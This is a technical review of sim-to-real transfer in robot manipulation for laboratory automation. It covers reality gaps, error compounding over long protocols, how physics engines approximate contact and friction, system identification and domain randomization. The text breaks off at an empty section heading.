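# Sim-to-Real Transfer in Robot Manipulation and What It Implies for Laboratory Automation

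## What sim-to-real transfer is and what laboratory work asks of a robot

Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy or program developed in a computer simulation and using it on a physical robot. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers train policies in simulation because practice there costs less than on a real robot. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a simulator runs many copies of a task in parallel at negligible extra cost and records every contact and object position, while each hour on a real robot needs hardware, an operator and a reset of the scene. Engineers also use simulators to test systems trained elsewhere, including general-purpose language models. Behaviour that works in simulation often fails on the physical robot, and in a laboratory such a failure can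 ruin the sample.

Hickok (2026) measured one such failure in *SO-101 Bench*. Hickok built a simulated copy of a tabletop with an SO-101 on it, a 3D-printed arm that costs about $120–150 in parts, and trained several policies only on simulated examples. One of them, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, had to pick up a single object and drop it in a plastic bin. It succeeded in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine on the physical arm, with the same network weights and starting layouts. Hickok attributes most of the trouble on such tasks to the real bin being far lighter than the simulated one. The arm knocks it aside, and an attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. The same nudge would spill a rack of open tubes. With only nine attempts, the 95% interval for the physical success rate is wide, roughly 12 to 65%, but it still lies below the interval for the simulated result, 70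 to 100%.

The simulator is the program that computes the artificial world. Its physics engine handles motion, contact and friction, and in Hickok's set-up it updates that world 240 times a second. An observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, which in this set-up means images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, plus the positions of the arm's joints. An action is a movement command, and the policy issues 30 of them a second. The success rate is the share of attempts that satisfy a stated rule, which differs between studies. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a study of robots that insert rods and assemble bolts, reports first-try success separately from overall success, which allows the robot to try the hole again after a miss. This distinction matters in a laboratory because a second try with a pipette tip may contaminate the sample, whereas with a rod it only takes a few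 more seconds.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

People use "the gap" for two things, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines them separately. Both definitions start from the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The world is in some state s, such as the true position of every tube and the volume in it. The robot takes an action a, and a transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The robot never observes s directly, and an observation model O(z | s) gives the probability of each sensor reading z. A reward function scores what happens.

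A simulator has its own transition and observation models, which only approximate the real ones. The reality gap is the difference between them, and its main parts are

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

where D is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie and E averages over what occurs in the real environment. Neither line contains a policy's score. The performance gap, by contrast, belongs to one particular policy π:

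G_perf(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

Here J is the policy's expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and later rewards count in full, J is the success rate. GR00T's performance gap on the single-object bin task is then 1.00 − 0.33, or 67 percentage points.

A policy can perform about as well on hardware as in simulation even when the two differ considerably, provided the differences don't affect the outcome. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) describes a robot with a compliant body that hugs and lifts large objects. Its developers did not check the simulation against experimental data before training, and the simulation omits the robot's cover. The policy still lifted objects in 88% of 25 physical attempts, compared with 94.1% of 1,000 simulated ones, probably because a soft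 body tolerates errors in force and position. The missing cover may explain why objects slipped more often on the hardware (12% compared with 3.4%). These results are consistent with theory. *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a bound on performance for a simulator whose rewards and transition probabilities stay within fixed errors for every state and action. The bound describes the worst case, and a given policy may never visit the states where the simulator is badly wrong. In the bin example, by contrast, a single wrong mass did affect the outcome.

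A small performance gap also doesn't prove that a robot is skilled. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks with robot arms, each in a real scene and a matched simulation. On the four hardest tasks, which include unscrewing a bottle cap, the model failed every attempt in both settings, so the gap was zero. On the five easiest, it did slightly better in reality, succeeding in 12 of 15 attempts compared with 10 of 15 in simulation. Reporting the gap as an absolute value hides whether the model did better in reality or in simulation. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sign, subtracting the real score from the simulated one.

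### Four sources of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Dynamics covers how things move when a robot pushes, grips or pours them. A simulator may get dynamics wrong by using too simple a model, such as one that treats flexible parts as rigid or reduces contact to a few points, or by using a sound model with wrong parameter values. In *MATTERIX* (2026), a project that builds simulated copies of chemistry laboratories, a robot poured different amounts in simulation and in reality. The starting volumes and beaker sizes differed slightly, and the real liquid did not behave like the simulated one.

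Simulated depth cameras tend to return a clean distance for every pixel, while real ones miss pixels at object edges and produce noise that varies with the surface. A real camera can also look through a clear vial and measure the distance to the bench behind it. When *CAPER* (2026), a system for chemistry tasks such as pouring and stirring, moved from simulation to a real bench, most of the drop in performance came from perception errors in locating objects and estimating depth.

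Simulated and real robots also differ in actuation, the path from a command to a motion. Many simulated motors respond at once and in exact proportion to the command, while real ones lag, have slack in their gears, and may not move at all for very small commands. This matters when a robot lowers a tube into a rack with a millimetre of clearance or presses a pipette plunger to its first stop, because both tasks depend on very small commands.

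System design covers everything around the robot, including network delays, safety stops, control rates, and how an experiment is reset. A simulator can return a tube upright to its rack between attempts, and it can score a transfer from exact contacts or volumes that no sensor on the bench measures. In Hickok's tests of a language model, the simulator pauses while the model computes, but the real arm holds still as time passes. The median physical attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the learned policy the model used for grasping. Such delays don't matter for rigid toys, but they do for an evaporating solvent or a dish of cells outside its incubator.

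Da and colleagues divide the field differently, into observation, action, transition and reward, which makes a badly chosen reward a separate source of the sim-to-real gap. Either scheme can help diagnose a failed transfer. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends replaying the same sequence of commands in simulation and on the hardware. If the motions diverge, the fault lies in the dynamics or the motors, because the replay doesn't use the cameras. Remedies such as measuring the robot's parameters or training across many varied simulations work only on the source they address.

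### Kinds of laboratory robot

How much of this matters depends on the machine. A fixed liquid handler moves pipettes on a gantry over a deck where every plate has an assigned place, so it can follow a script and needs little perception. Its typical faults are therefore narrow. One example, from *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026), is a "no liquid detected" error, which may mean an empty well, a misaligned plate or momentary sensor noise. Dedicated hardware can be very reliable at its one job. The machine in *An Open-source Capping Machine Suitable for Confined Spaces* (2025) capped and uncapped vials with a 100% success rate.

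A robot arm at a bench can in principle handle whatever a person left there, so it has to find each object and cope when one is slightly out of place. Arms and liquid handlers often work together; in MATTERIX, an arm sets up a station built around an OT-2, a small commercial liquid handler. A mobile manipulator, which is an arm on a driving base, can use instruments that stand metres apart. *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026) recounts that one built by Burger and colleagues ran 688 experiments in eight days. The drawback of mobility, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, is that the state or identity of a sample needs tracking at every handover between stations.

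Dual-arm robots exist because much bench work takes two hands. One task set by Yu and colleagues requires a robot to unscrew a nut with one gripper while holding the loose bolt steady with the other. Maholo, a dual-arm laboratory robot, has done cell-culture work, including a search for a better protocol for turning cells into a desired type.

### Three roles for a language model

A language model can help control any of these machines, with varying degrees of directness. It can plan over skills, choosing from pre-built operations ("uncap the tube", "pour") and leaving the movement to whatever implements them. It can also write code that locates objects in camera images, computes positions and commands the arm, and it can revise that code after seeing the result. Under direct control, it chooses each movement itself, with no separate trained policy underneath.

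Hickok compared versions of these roles using one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the same 60 simulated tasks. Direct control succeeded on 35% of them. Writing programs raised that to 67%, and programs that handed the grasping to a learned policy reached 85%, although that policy alone reached 53%. Grasping accounts for much of the spread. Under direct control, the model put a single object in a bin in one of twelve attempts, but it handled the spatial tasks reasonably well. Each score therefore measures the whole system. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, make this a general rule and treat the model, the software that connects it to the world, and the environment as one unit of analysis.

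The role also determines where the reality gap affects a system. A planner is affected when its skills fail, and it may not receive information about why they failed. The gap affects a program writer through its measurements, which it can sometimes repeat, and a direct controller at every movement.

### How errors compound

Laboratory protocols are long, and a run usually counts only if every step works. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step protocol therefore succeeds about 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time when each is 99% reliable. To finish nine in ten runs of that protocol, the robot needs about 99.5% reliability on every step.

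Retrying changes the arithmetic. If the robot notices every failure and can try once more under the same conditions, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Per-step success rises from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the 20-step run from 0.36 to 0.95. But a retry helps only if the robot notices the failure and the failure has left the sample intact. Let c be the share of failures that meet both conditions. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)cp, and a 20-step run as follows:

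| Success per attempt | No retry | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The weak assumption is independence, because a misplaced camera spoils the second attempt as well as the first. A useful retry therefore often has to change something. *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent removing the cap from a reagent bottle with a real arm. The gripper closed on nothing three times, which the agent could tell from the jaw opening, the motor effort and the camera images. It backed off, reoriented the arm, and then gripped the cap. Errors also build up within a step. *Physical AI* cites a 2010 result of Ross and Bagnell that if a policy imitating an expert errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, its excess cost over T decisions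 can grow as T²ε, because one mistake leads to situations that the training examples never covered. At 30 commands a second, a ten-second movement contains 300 decisions.

Physical robots succeed less often on longer tasks, as expected. CAPER succeeded in 62.5 to 75% of attempts at picking and placing, pouring and stirring, but in 50% and 25% of attempts at two much longer procedures. *LabDex* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory handling, tested three learned policies on a full workflow, and none finished it. The best policy completed 0.62 skills on average and mostly got stuck setting a funnel on a flask after picking the funnel up.

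Failures are hard to detect. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell if simulated laboratory operations had failed. General-purpose models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, were right 47 to 60% of the time, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. A model trained for the task was right 90.8% of the time, and using it to supervise robot policies raised their success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points. The capping-machine study reports an accident caused by an undetected failure at a commercial Chemspeed station. The station failed to remove the cap from a defective vial, continued as if it had, and crashed when it tried to put the whole vial into the rack meant for caps.

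Retrying cannot fix every failure. A robot can stand a toppled empty beaker up again, but it cannot put a spilled sample back or mend a broken tube, and repeating a half-finished dispense may give a well too much reagent. *BioAgent* (2026), a system for long laboratory protocols, therefore checks the current state of the experiment before deciding whether a step can run again or whether its starting conditions need restoring first. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure in five is irreversible, so that 1% of attempts ruin the sample. Even with unlimited retries, the chance of completing the 20-step run is then no higher than 0.81. After an irreversible failure, the robot has to start over with fresh material, if there is any, and Xu and colleagues would give the remade specimen a new identifier.

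## Contact and friction, and why physics engines disagree

Most steps in a laboratory protocol depend on contact, such as gripping a tube, sliding it into a rack or turning a cap on its thread. Physics engines use well-established equations to compute how an arm moves through free air, but they have to approximate what happens when it touches something. Real surfaces meet at microscopic bumps that stick, bend and interlock, and there are far too many of these to simulate at the scale of a robot. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that engines reproduce only two effects of contact: surfaces do not pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. Engines approximate these effects in different ways, so the same gripper can hold a tube in one engine and drop it in another.

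### One simulation step

An engine advances its world in short time steps. Take a 20 g tube standing on a bench and a step of one millisecond.

The engine first computes how everything would move if nothing touched. Gravity alone would give the tube a downward speed of 0.0098 m/s by the end of the step.

It then looks for contacts. For each pair of nearby objects, collision detection returns the gap d between their surfaces (negative if they overlap), the points where they touch, and the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the surfaces.

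Next come the contact forces. The normal force f_n and the gap obey the Signorini condition:

f_n ≥ 0,  d ≥ 0,  f_n · d = 0

The bench can push but not pull, the tube cannot enter the bench, and no force acts across a gap. Here the engine has to find the push that cancels the downward speed, which is 0.020 × 9.81 = 0.196 N. Coulomb's law then limits the sideways friction force f_t:

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n

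where μ is the coefficient of friction. In three dimensions, the forces that satisfy this rule fill a cone around the normal, the friction cone. Its half-angle is arctan μ, or about 27° at μ = 0.5 and 11° at μ = 0.2. If some force inside the cone is enough to prevent sliding, the object sticks. Otherwise it slides, and friction takes its maximum value and points against the motion. At μ = 0.5 the bench can resist a sideways push of up to 0.098 N at the tube's base. A push of 0.05 N leaves the tube where it is, while a push of 0.15 N makes it slide and accelerate at 2.6 m/s².

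Finally, the engine updates each object's velocity with these forces and moves the object accordingly.

Computing the contact forces is the hard part because a force at one contact changes the motion at others, and whether a contact sticks, slides or separates depends on forces the engine has not yet computed. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) note that the exact problem is non-convex, so standard optimization methods do not apply directly, and that several sets of forces may fit the same motion. Most engines therefore solve a simplified version of the problem.

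### Four simplifications and their artefacts

One option is to replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided. This turns the task into a linear complementarity problem, for which good solvers have existed for decades. But the friction force then tends towards the corners of the pyramid instead of directly opposing the motion. Le Lidec and colleagues re-implemented the main solvers in one code base to separate the contact models from the rest of each engine. With the pyramid, a cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways. Adding sides to the pyramid reduces the drift but takes more computation.

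MuJoCo, an engine popular in robot learning, keeps the round friction cone and relaxes the Signorini condition. This makes the problem convex, with a single solution that a solver can find quickly. But a normal force then acts on a sliding object across a small gap of about Δt · μ · v, where Δt is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and v the sliding speed. With a 2 ms step, μ = 0.5 and a speed of 0.1 m/s, the gap is 0.1 mm. *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (2024) gives an example in which a sphere sliding beneath a second plane rises, presses against that plane, and stops gaining speed when it should keep accelerating. MuJoCo also softens its contacts. Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) report in *Dojo* that objects sink into each other as a result, and that objects that should be at rest creep.

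Drake, in the version that Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) tested in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, treats a contact as a stiff spring with damping:

f_n = k · δ · (1 + b · δ̇), and never below zero

where δ is the depth of overlap, δ̇ its rate of change, k the stiffness and b the dissipation. There is no force without overlap, so touching objects always sink into each other a little. At a stiffness of 10,800 N/m, a squeeze of 0.3 N produces an overlap of 0.03 mm. Stiffer contacts overlap less but need shorter time steps. Drake also smooths Coulomb's law, so that friction needs a little sliding before it produces any force. Its newer solver, SAP, is a convex one, and Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands and their simulators, notes that it makes sliding objects glide above the surface, as MuJoCo does.

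Bullet, which comes from computer graphics, corrects one contact at a time, cycling through the contacts and stopping after a fixed number of rounds even if the forces have not settled. A spring-like correction then pushes overlapping objects apart. Solvers of this type work poorly when a heavy object presses on a light one. In an extreme test by Le Lidec and colleagues, with a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, these solvers failed to converge. They also produce internal forces, which squeeze or stretch an object without moving it and which a real force sensor might not register. Abuelsamen argues that grasping is prone to both problems because a hand presses on a light object at several points at once.

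These artefacts do not always matter. When Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot, the choice of contact model hardly changed its speed on flat, grippy ground but did change it on bumpy, slippery ground. A gripper holding a smooth tube with barely enough force is closer to the slippery case.

### A grasp in numbers

Suppose two fingers hold a tube of mass m from opposite sides, each pressing with force N. Each can supply at most μN of upward friction, so the tube stays up only if 2μN ≥ mg. The smallest squeeze that works is

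N = mg / (2μ)

To hold a 20 g tube, each of two fingers must squeeze with at least 0.20 N if the friction coefficient μ is 0.5, and 0.49 N if it is 0.2. A policy that has learned to squeeze with 0.3 N holds the tube at μ = 0.5 with about 50% to spare. At μ = 0.2, the same squeeze supplies only 0.12 N of friction against a weight of 0.196 N, and the tube falls about 2 cm in the first tenth of a second. The squeeze fails at any coefficient below 0.33, and this threshold rises if the arm accelerates upwards.

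The contact model can change the outcome even when μ stays fixed. At μ = 0.25, a tube squeezed with 0.3 N should fall. But a four-sided friction pyramid of the kind that Le Lidec and colleagues describe allows 41% more friction towards its corners than towards its sides. If the corners happen to point up and down, the fingers can supply 0.21 N and the tube stays in the gripper. If the sides face up and down instead, the fingers can supply only 0.15 N and the tube falls. Softened friction can also let a tube that should stay put slip slowly through the fingers. That grasp might pass a short test but would fail during a long transfer across the bench.

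### Comparisons with measured motion

Two older studies compared engines with real motion. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) tracked a Kinova arm with 24 motion-capture cameras accurate to a millimetre. They repeated each of three movements 20 times and left most simulator settings at their defaults. In the hardest task, the arm pushed an 88 g plastic cube, which slid 97.5 mm and turned by less than a degree. MuJoCo moved the cube 113.7 mm and one version of Bullet moved it 86.9 mm. Those distances are reasonable, but both engines also tipped the cube through 90°, which would have spilled the contents of an open tube. In PyBullet, another simulator built on Bullet, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. PyBullet nonetheless had the lowest accumulated position error on that task, so a simulator can score well on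 trajectory and still fail completely to reproduce the task.

Bullet's results also depended on the software around it. In a two-joint movement without contact, PyBullet accumulated 7 m of error over all time steps, while Bullet inside the simulator V-REP accumulated about 80 m. Collins and colleagues suggest that different default settings were one cause, since V-REP used a time step five times as long.

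Acosta and colleagues tested the engines under more favorable conditions, choosing for each the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The last column below applies the grasp formula to each coefficient.

| | Friction coefficient | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Squeeze needed for a 20 g tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
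| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.98 N |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.45 N |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.27 N |
| Real cube (tilt test) | 0.18 | – | – | 0.55 N |

Drake and Bullet reproduced the tosses about equally well with friction coefficients that differ by a factor of 3.6, probably because each best-fit coefficient partly compensates for other errors in its engine's contact model. Each coefficient is therefore specific to one engine and one kind of motion, and may not describe the surface itself. A gripper squeezing with 0.3 N would hold the tube at Bullet's coefficient but drop it at the other three, including the measured one. The errors are also best-case figures, because the same tosses were used for fitting and scoring.

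Neither comparison includes the GPU engines in which researchers now train many robot hands. These engines run thousands of copies of a scene on one graphics processor. Acosta and colleagues considered the GPU engine Isaac Gym but left it out because users could not yet adjust the softness of its contacts, and without that adjustment it matched the tosses poorly. Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Gym cut the time to train a hand to turn a cube from 30 hours on a large cluster to under an hour on a single processor. GPU engines still approximate contact, and it is now harder to tell from a simulator's name which approximation it uses. For example, the training framework Isaac Lab can run on Nvidia's PhysX engine or on a GPU version of MuJoCo's solver, which make different contact errors.

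In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three current simulators with motion capture of 20 real trials of each motion. They entered measured friction, mass and bounciness and left other settings at their defaults. The table shows each simulator's error divided by the typical deviation of one real trial from the average, so a value below 1 means the simulation was closer to the average than a typical real trial.

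| Motion | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Falling plastic wedges and pyramids | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |

Two of the three simulators now reproduce steady sliding to within experimental scatter. Landings on edges and corners vary widely between them, and none reproduces the bounce well. Tuning might reduce these errors, since Newton's poor turntable result comes from default settings.

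Tuning for one engine may not carry over to another. In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the contact settings of five objects in MuJoCo until the simulated motion matched a recording of a real robot, then replayed the same commands in PhysX. The new settings reduced the error for a kettle in both engines, but for a sponge they raised the error in PhysX from 25.5 mm to 524.6 mm, and the robot failed to lift it. A pen, which is close in shape to a sample tube, rolled away in PhysX before the gripper closed. The researchers fixed both tasks with settings made for PhysX, including heavy damping of the pen's rotation. Both tasks then succeeded with either the original or the tuned object settings, so success alone did not show that the tuning was right.

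### What agreement between engines is worth

Two physics engines can agree and both be wrong, because engines share many simplifications, such as rigid bodies and forces that act at single points. A developer who has no real robot and checks a policy in a second engine may therefore miss errors common to both. Acosta and colleagues found several tosses that all three engines reproduced badly, often when an edge or corner struck the table while sliding. They also simulated jumps by a two-legged robot in Drake and MuJoCo. When the robot landed on the backs of its feet, both engines exaggerated the twist that followed, possibly because a real foot touches the ground over an area, which resists twisting in a way that contact at a single point cannot.

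The value of agreement between two physics engines depends on how independent their errors are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a simulated result has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, a second engine agrees 95% of the time. If it is wrong, the second engine still agrees 70% of the time, because it makes the same simplifications. Agreement then raises the chance that the result is right to only 58%, while disagreement lowers it to 14%. If the second engine agreed with wrong results only 10% of the time, agreement would raise the chance to 90%.

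Engines used to check each other are often not very independent. Yang and colleagues caution that MuJoCo and its GPU version, MuJoCo Warp, are related, so a match between them is little evidence about the real object. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a new engine that computes contact forces by formula, without repeated solving, and runs two to three times faster in crowded scenes. The paper checks the engine's physical fidelity against MuJoCo Warp, with the same collision detection and time integration in both. This is a sensible test of whether one engine can replace the other, but it would miss any error common to both.

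Disagreement is more informative because it shows that a result depends on the engine. Collins and colleagues describe earlier work in which Eaton evolved movements for a humanoid robot in one simulator and used a second to discard those that exploited unrealistic physics. The remaining movements worked better on the real robot, after a small manual fix. However, disagreement doesn't show which engine is wrong, and the policy may not be the problem. The sponge failed in PhysX because its settings suited MuJoCo, so a fair comparison requires tuning each engine separately.

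### Tubes, caps and pipette tips

Inserting a tube into a rack brings a thin rim against the edge of a hole, and collision detection is weakest at sharp edges. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points, none of which was right in every test. Contact errors can make insertion harder or easier than it is in reality. A false gap of 0.1 mm on each side makes a close-fitting hole tighter, while soft contacts let the tube sink into the wall and slide past a misalignment that would jam a real tube. According to Abuelsamen, Nvidia reduces the reward in its simulated assembly tasks as this overlap approaches a millimetre. In a rack with a millimetre of clearance, that much overlap would hide most of the difficulty of insertion.

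The thread of a screw cap touches along a spiral at many points at once, which is where a solver that stops early is least reliable. Two fingers that press with force N on a cap of radius r can apply a torque of at most 2μNr before they slip. For a 6 mm radius and a 5 N squeeze, this is 0.030 N·m at μ = 0.5 and 0.012 N·m at μ = 0.2, so a cap that opens easily in one engine may not move in another. When the same fingers lift a tube away from its centre of mass, soft finger pads resist its swinging. Engines that model each finger as a single point of contact omit this resistance, so several engines could predict the same swing even though it never happens on the bench. Borse and colleagues include this resistance to twisting in their engine, but it needs another friction coefficient.

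Seating a pipette tip is even harder to simulate with rigid bodies, because a real tip stretches slightly over the end of the pipette, and that stretch grips and seals it. A rigid tip cannot stretch, so the simulated grip comes from the overlap and stiffness the developer has allowed, and the simulation contains no seal. Two engines may both report a seated tip because both check only its position. A policy that uses force to assess the fit can also get it wrong because of internal forces from the solver. Weighing the liquid that a real tip delivers, or measuring the force needed to pull the tip off, would test the fit directly.

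## Fitting the simulator to the robot and training across many simulators

A simulator needs numbers that its developer seldom knows exactly, such as the mass of a tube, the friction of its wall, the lag of a motor or the position of a camera. One wrong number can make a policy fail, as the mass of Hickok's bin did. In system identification, engineers estimate the numbers from measurements of the real robot, then train the policy in one simulator with those settings. In domain randomization, they treat the numbers as uncertain and train the policy across many simulators with different settings, so that the real robot's conditions resemble one more variation. Many of the best-known systems combine the two methods.

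### Estimating the parameters

Let θ stand for the list of unknown parameters. The engineer sends the robot a series of commands and records the state s at each time step t. The simulator then replays the same commands with a trial value of θ. The least-squares estimate is the θ whose replays stay closest to the recordings:

θ̂ = argmin_θ Σ_i Σ_t ‖ s_real(i, t) − s_sim(i, t; θ) ‖²

where i counts the recordings. For a single recording, the inner sum divided by the number of time steps is what Aljalbout and colleagues call the offline replay error. Contact makes this error jump, because a tiny change in friction can decide whether a cube slides or tips over. Engineers therefore often search by trial: they simulate a batch of parameter values, keep the best and draw the next batch near them.

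Calibration usually starts with the sensors, because every later fit relies on their readings. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) calibrated OpenAI's Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose joint sensors measure magnetic fields. They put tracking markers on the fingertips and adjusted the conversion from magnetic reading to joint angle until the fingertip positions calculated from those angles matched the tracked ones.

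A camera has internal parameters, such as focal length and lens distortion, and external ones, which are its position and direction relative to the robot. To estimate them, an engineer photographs a printed pattern of known size from several angles. Software then finds the values that best predict where the pattern's corners appear in the images.

To measure the delay, the engineer sends a sudden command and times how long the robot takes to start moving. The engineer has to do this before fitting the joint parameters, because a late response can look like a heavily damped one. On the Shadow Hand, the neural network alone took about 25 ms of each 80 ms cycle to compute an action.

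To fit the joints, Andrychowicz and colleagues moved each finger fully inward and outward to find its limits, then made it oscillate to measure how it responded. The recording lasted a few minutes. Software replayed the commands in MuJoCo and compared the simulated joint angles with the recorded ones after one second of motion. It adjusted one parameter at a time and ignored changes that improved the match by less than 0.1%. It fitted 264 values in all, including damping, stiffness, static friction and the slack in each motor's tendons.

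A simple way to measure the coefficient of friction between an object and a surface is to tilt the surface until the object slides. The coefficient is the tangent of that angle, so a coefficient of 0.18 corresponds to about 10°. The best-fitting coefficient can differ from the measured one, as it did for the cube that Acosta and colleagues tossed, so engineers often use the measurement only as a starting point for the fit.

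### What a recording cannot tell apart

Some parameters remain unknown however carefully the engineer measures, because different values produce the same recording. Suppose a robot pushes an object across a bench at constant speed. The force it needs is

F = μ m g

where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 g tube with μ = 0.5 and a 50 g tube with μ = 0.2 both need 0.098 N. The push reveals the product of mass and friction, and repeating it a thousand times only gives that product more precisely. Engineers call mass and friction unidentifiable from such data.

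This ambiguity is harmless when simulating a later push at constant speed but serious for a grasp, because the squeeze required from each finger, mg/(2μ), depends on the ratio of mass to friction. The first tube needs 0.20 N from each finger and the second needs 1.23 N. A least-squares program might return either pair of values, and either would appear to reproduce the push perfectly.

The robot can distinguish the two tubes by accelerating them, which takes a force of μmg + ma. At an acceleration a of 1 m/s², the lighter tube needs 0.118 N and the heavier one 0.148 N. Lifting a tube would give its mass directly, and letting it slide to a stop would give its friction coefficient.

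The Fisher information matrix expresses how much a motion reveals. For force readings with random noise of standard deviation σ, it is

I(θ) = σ⁻² Σ_t ∇F_t ∇F_tᵀ

where ∇F_t lists how much the force at time t would change with each parameter. A result called the Cramér–Rao bound states that no unbiased estimate can have a covariance smaller than the inverse of this matrix. At constant speed, ∇F is (μg, mg) at every moment. The matrix then contains information about only one combination of the two parameters and has no inverse, so the other combination can take any value. An accelerated push adds the gradient (μg + a, mg), which points in another direction, and the inverse exists.

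Active identification uses this quantity to choose the robot's movements. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *ASID*, train an exploration policy in simulation that makes the expected estimation error as small as possible:

π_exp = argmin_π E_θ [ trace( I(θ, π)⁻¹ ) ]

The average over θ is needed because the true parameters are still unknown. The robot runs one exploratory episode, software fits the simulator to it, and a second policy learns the task in the fitted simulator. This works because exploring requires less precision than the task. Almost any contact with a ball reveals something about its mass, but hitting the ball to a chosen spot requires knowing the mass beforehand.

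In one real test, a robot arm had to balance a rod with hidden weights on a narrow ledge. ASID succeeded in six of nine attempts, while a policy trained with domain randomization and no exploration failed all nine. ASID did worst, with one success in three, when the centre of mass lay near the middle of the rod, where the fit was ambiguous. In a table game of sliding a puck into a target zone, ASID succeeded in seven of ten shots and domain randomization in three of ten. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 1% of the time with the rod and about 18% of the time with the puck. A partly filled tube poses the same problem as the rod, because its balance point depends on how much liquid it holds.

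### Rebuilding a scene from video

Real-to-sim methods extend identification from a few parameters to the whole scene. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single video of a tabletop. It estimates depth, then cuts out one object at a time and fills in the image behind it. A generative model turns each cut-out into a 3D shape, and another program aligns the shape with the scene. A vision-language model assigns each object a mass and a friction coefficient, and a physics engine separates any objects that overlap. The process takes roughly five minutes per object.

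The reconstruction measures shape and position, but its values for mass and friction are only guesses. Many tasks can be done with such guesses, since a firm grip lifts a pot whether it weighs 400 g or 600 g, but Hickok's bin task needed more accurate values.

*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) separates appearance from physics more sharply. It turns a video of the workspace into a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can render from any viewpoint. The physics engine simulates only the robot, the movable objects and a flat supporting surface, while the rest of the scene is only rendered. A planning program works out how to perform a task given in words, and the system renders its successful runs as training images for the policy. The method assumes that objects are rigid and the workspace stays still, which is true of a rack of closed tubes but not of a bench with a coil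 of tubing on it.

### Training across many simulators

System identification produces one estimate θ̂, and the policy then maximizes its expected return J(π, θ̂) in that one simulator. Domain randomization replaces the estimate with a distribution p(θ) and maximizes the average:

π* = argmax_π E_{θ ~ p(θ)} [ J(π, θ) ]

The simulator draws new parameters at the start of each training episode, and the policy never receives their values. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), the idea goes back at least to 1997, when Jakobi proposed slightly varying the parts of a simulator that have a basis in reality and completely varying the parts that have none, so that an evolved controller could not come to depend on them.

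Visual randomization varies the colours, textures, lighting and viewpoint in the robot's camera images, while dynamics randomization varies the mass, friction, motor strength and delay that determine how the world responds to its actions. A policy can learn to ignore the colour of the bench because it does not affect a tube's position. It cannot ignore the tube's mass, because the right force for a push depends on it, so it has to infer the mass from what happens when it acts. Policies trained with dynamics randomization therefore often have a memory of recent observations and actions, which they use to perform a kind of system identification while they work.

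### The classic experiments

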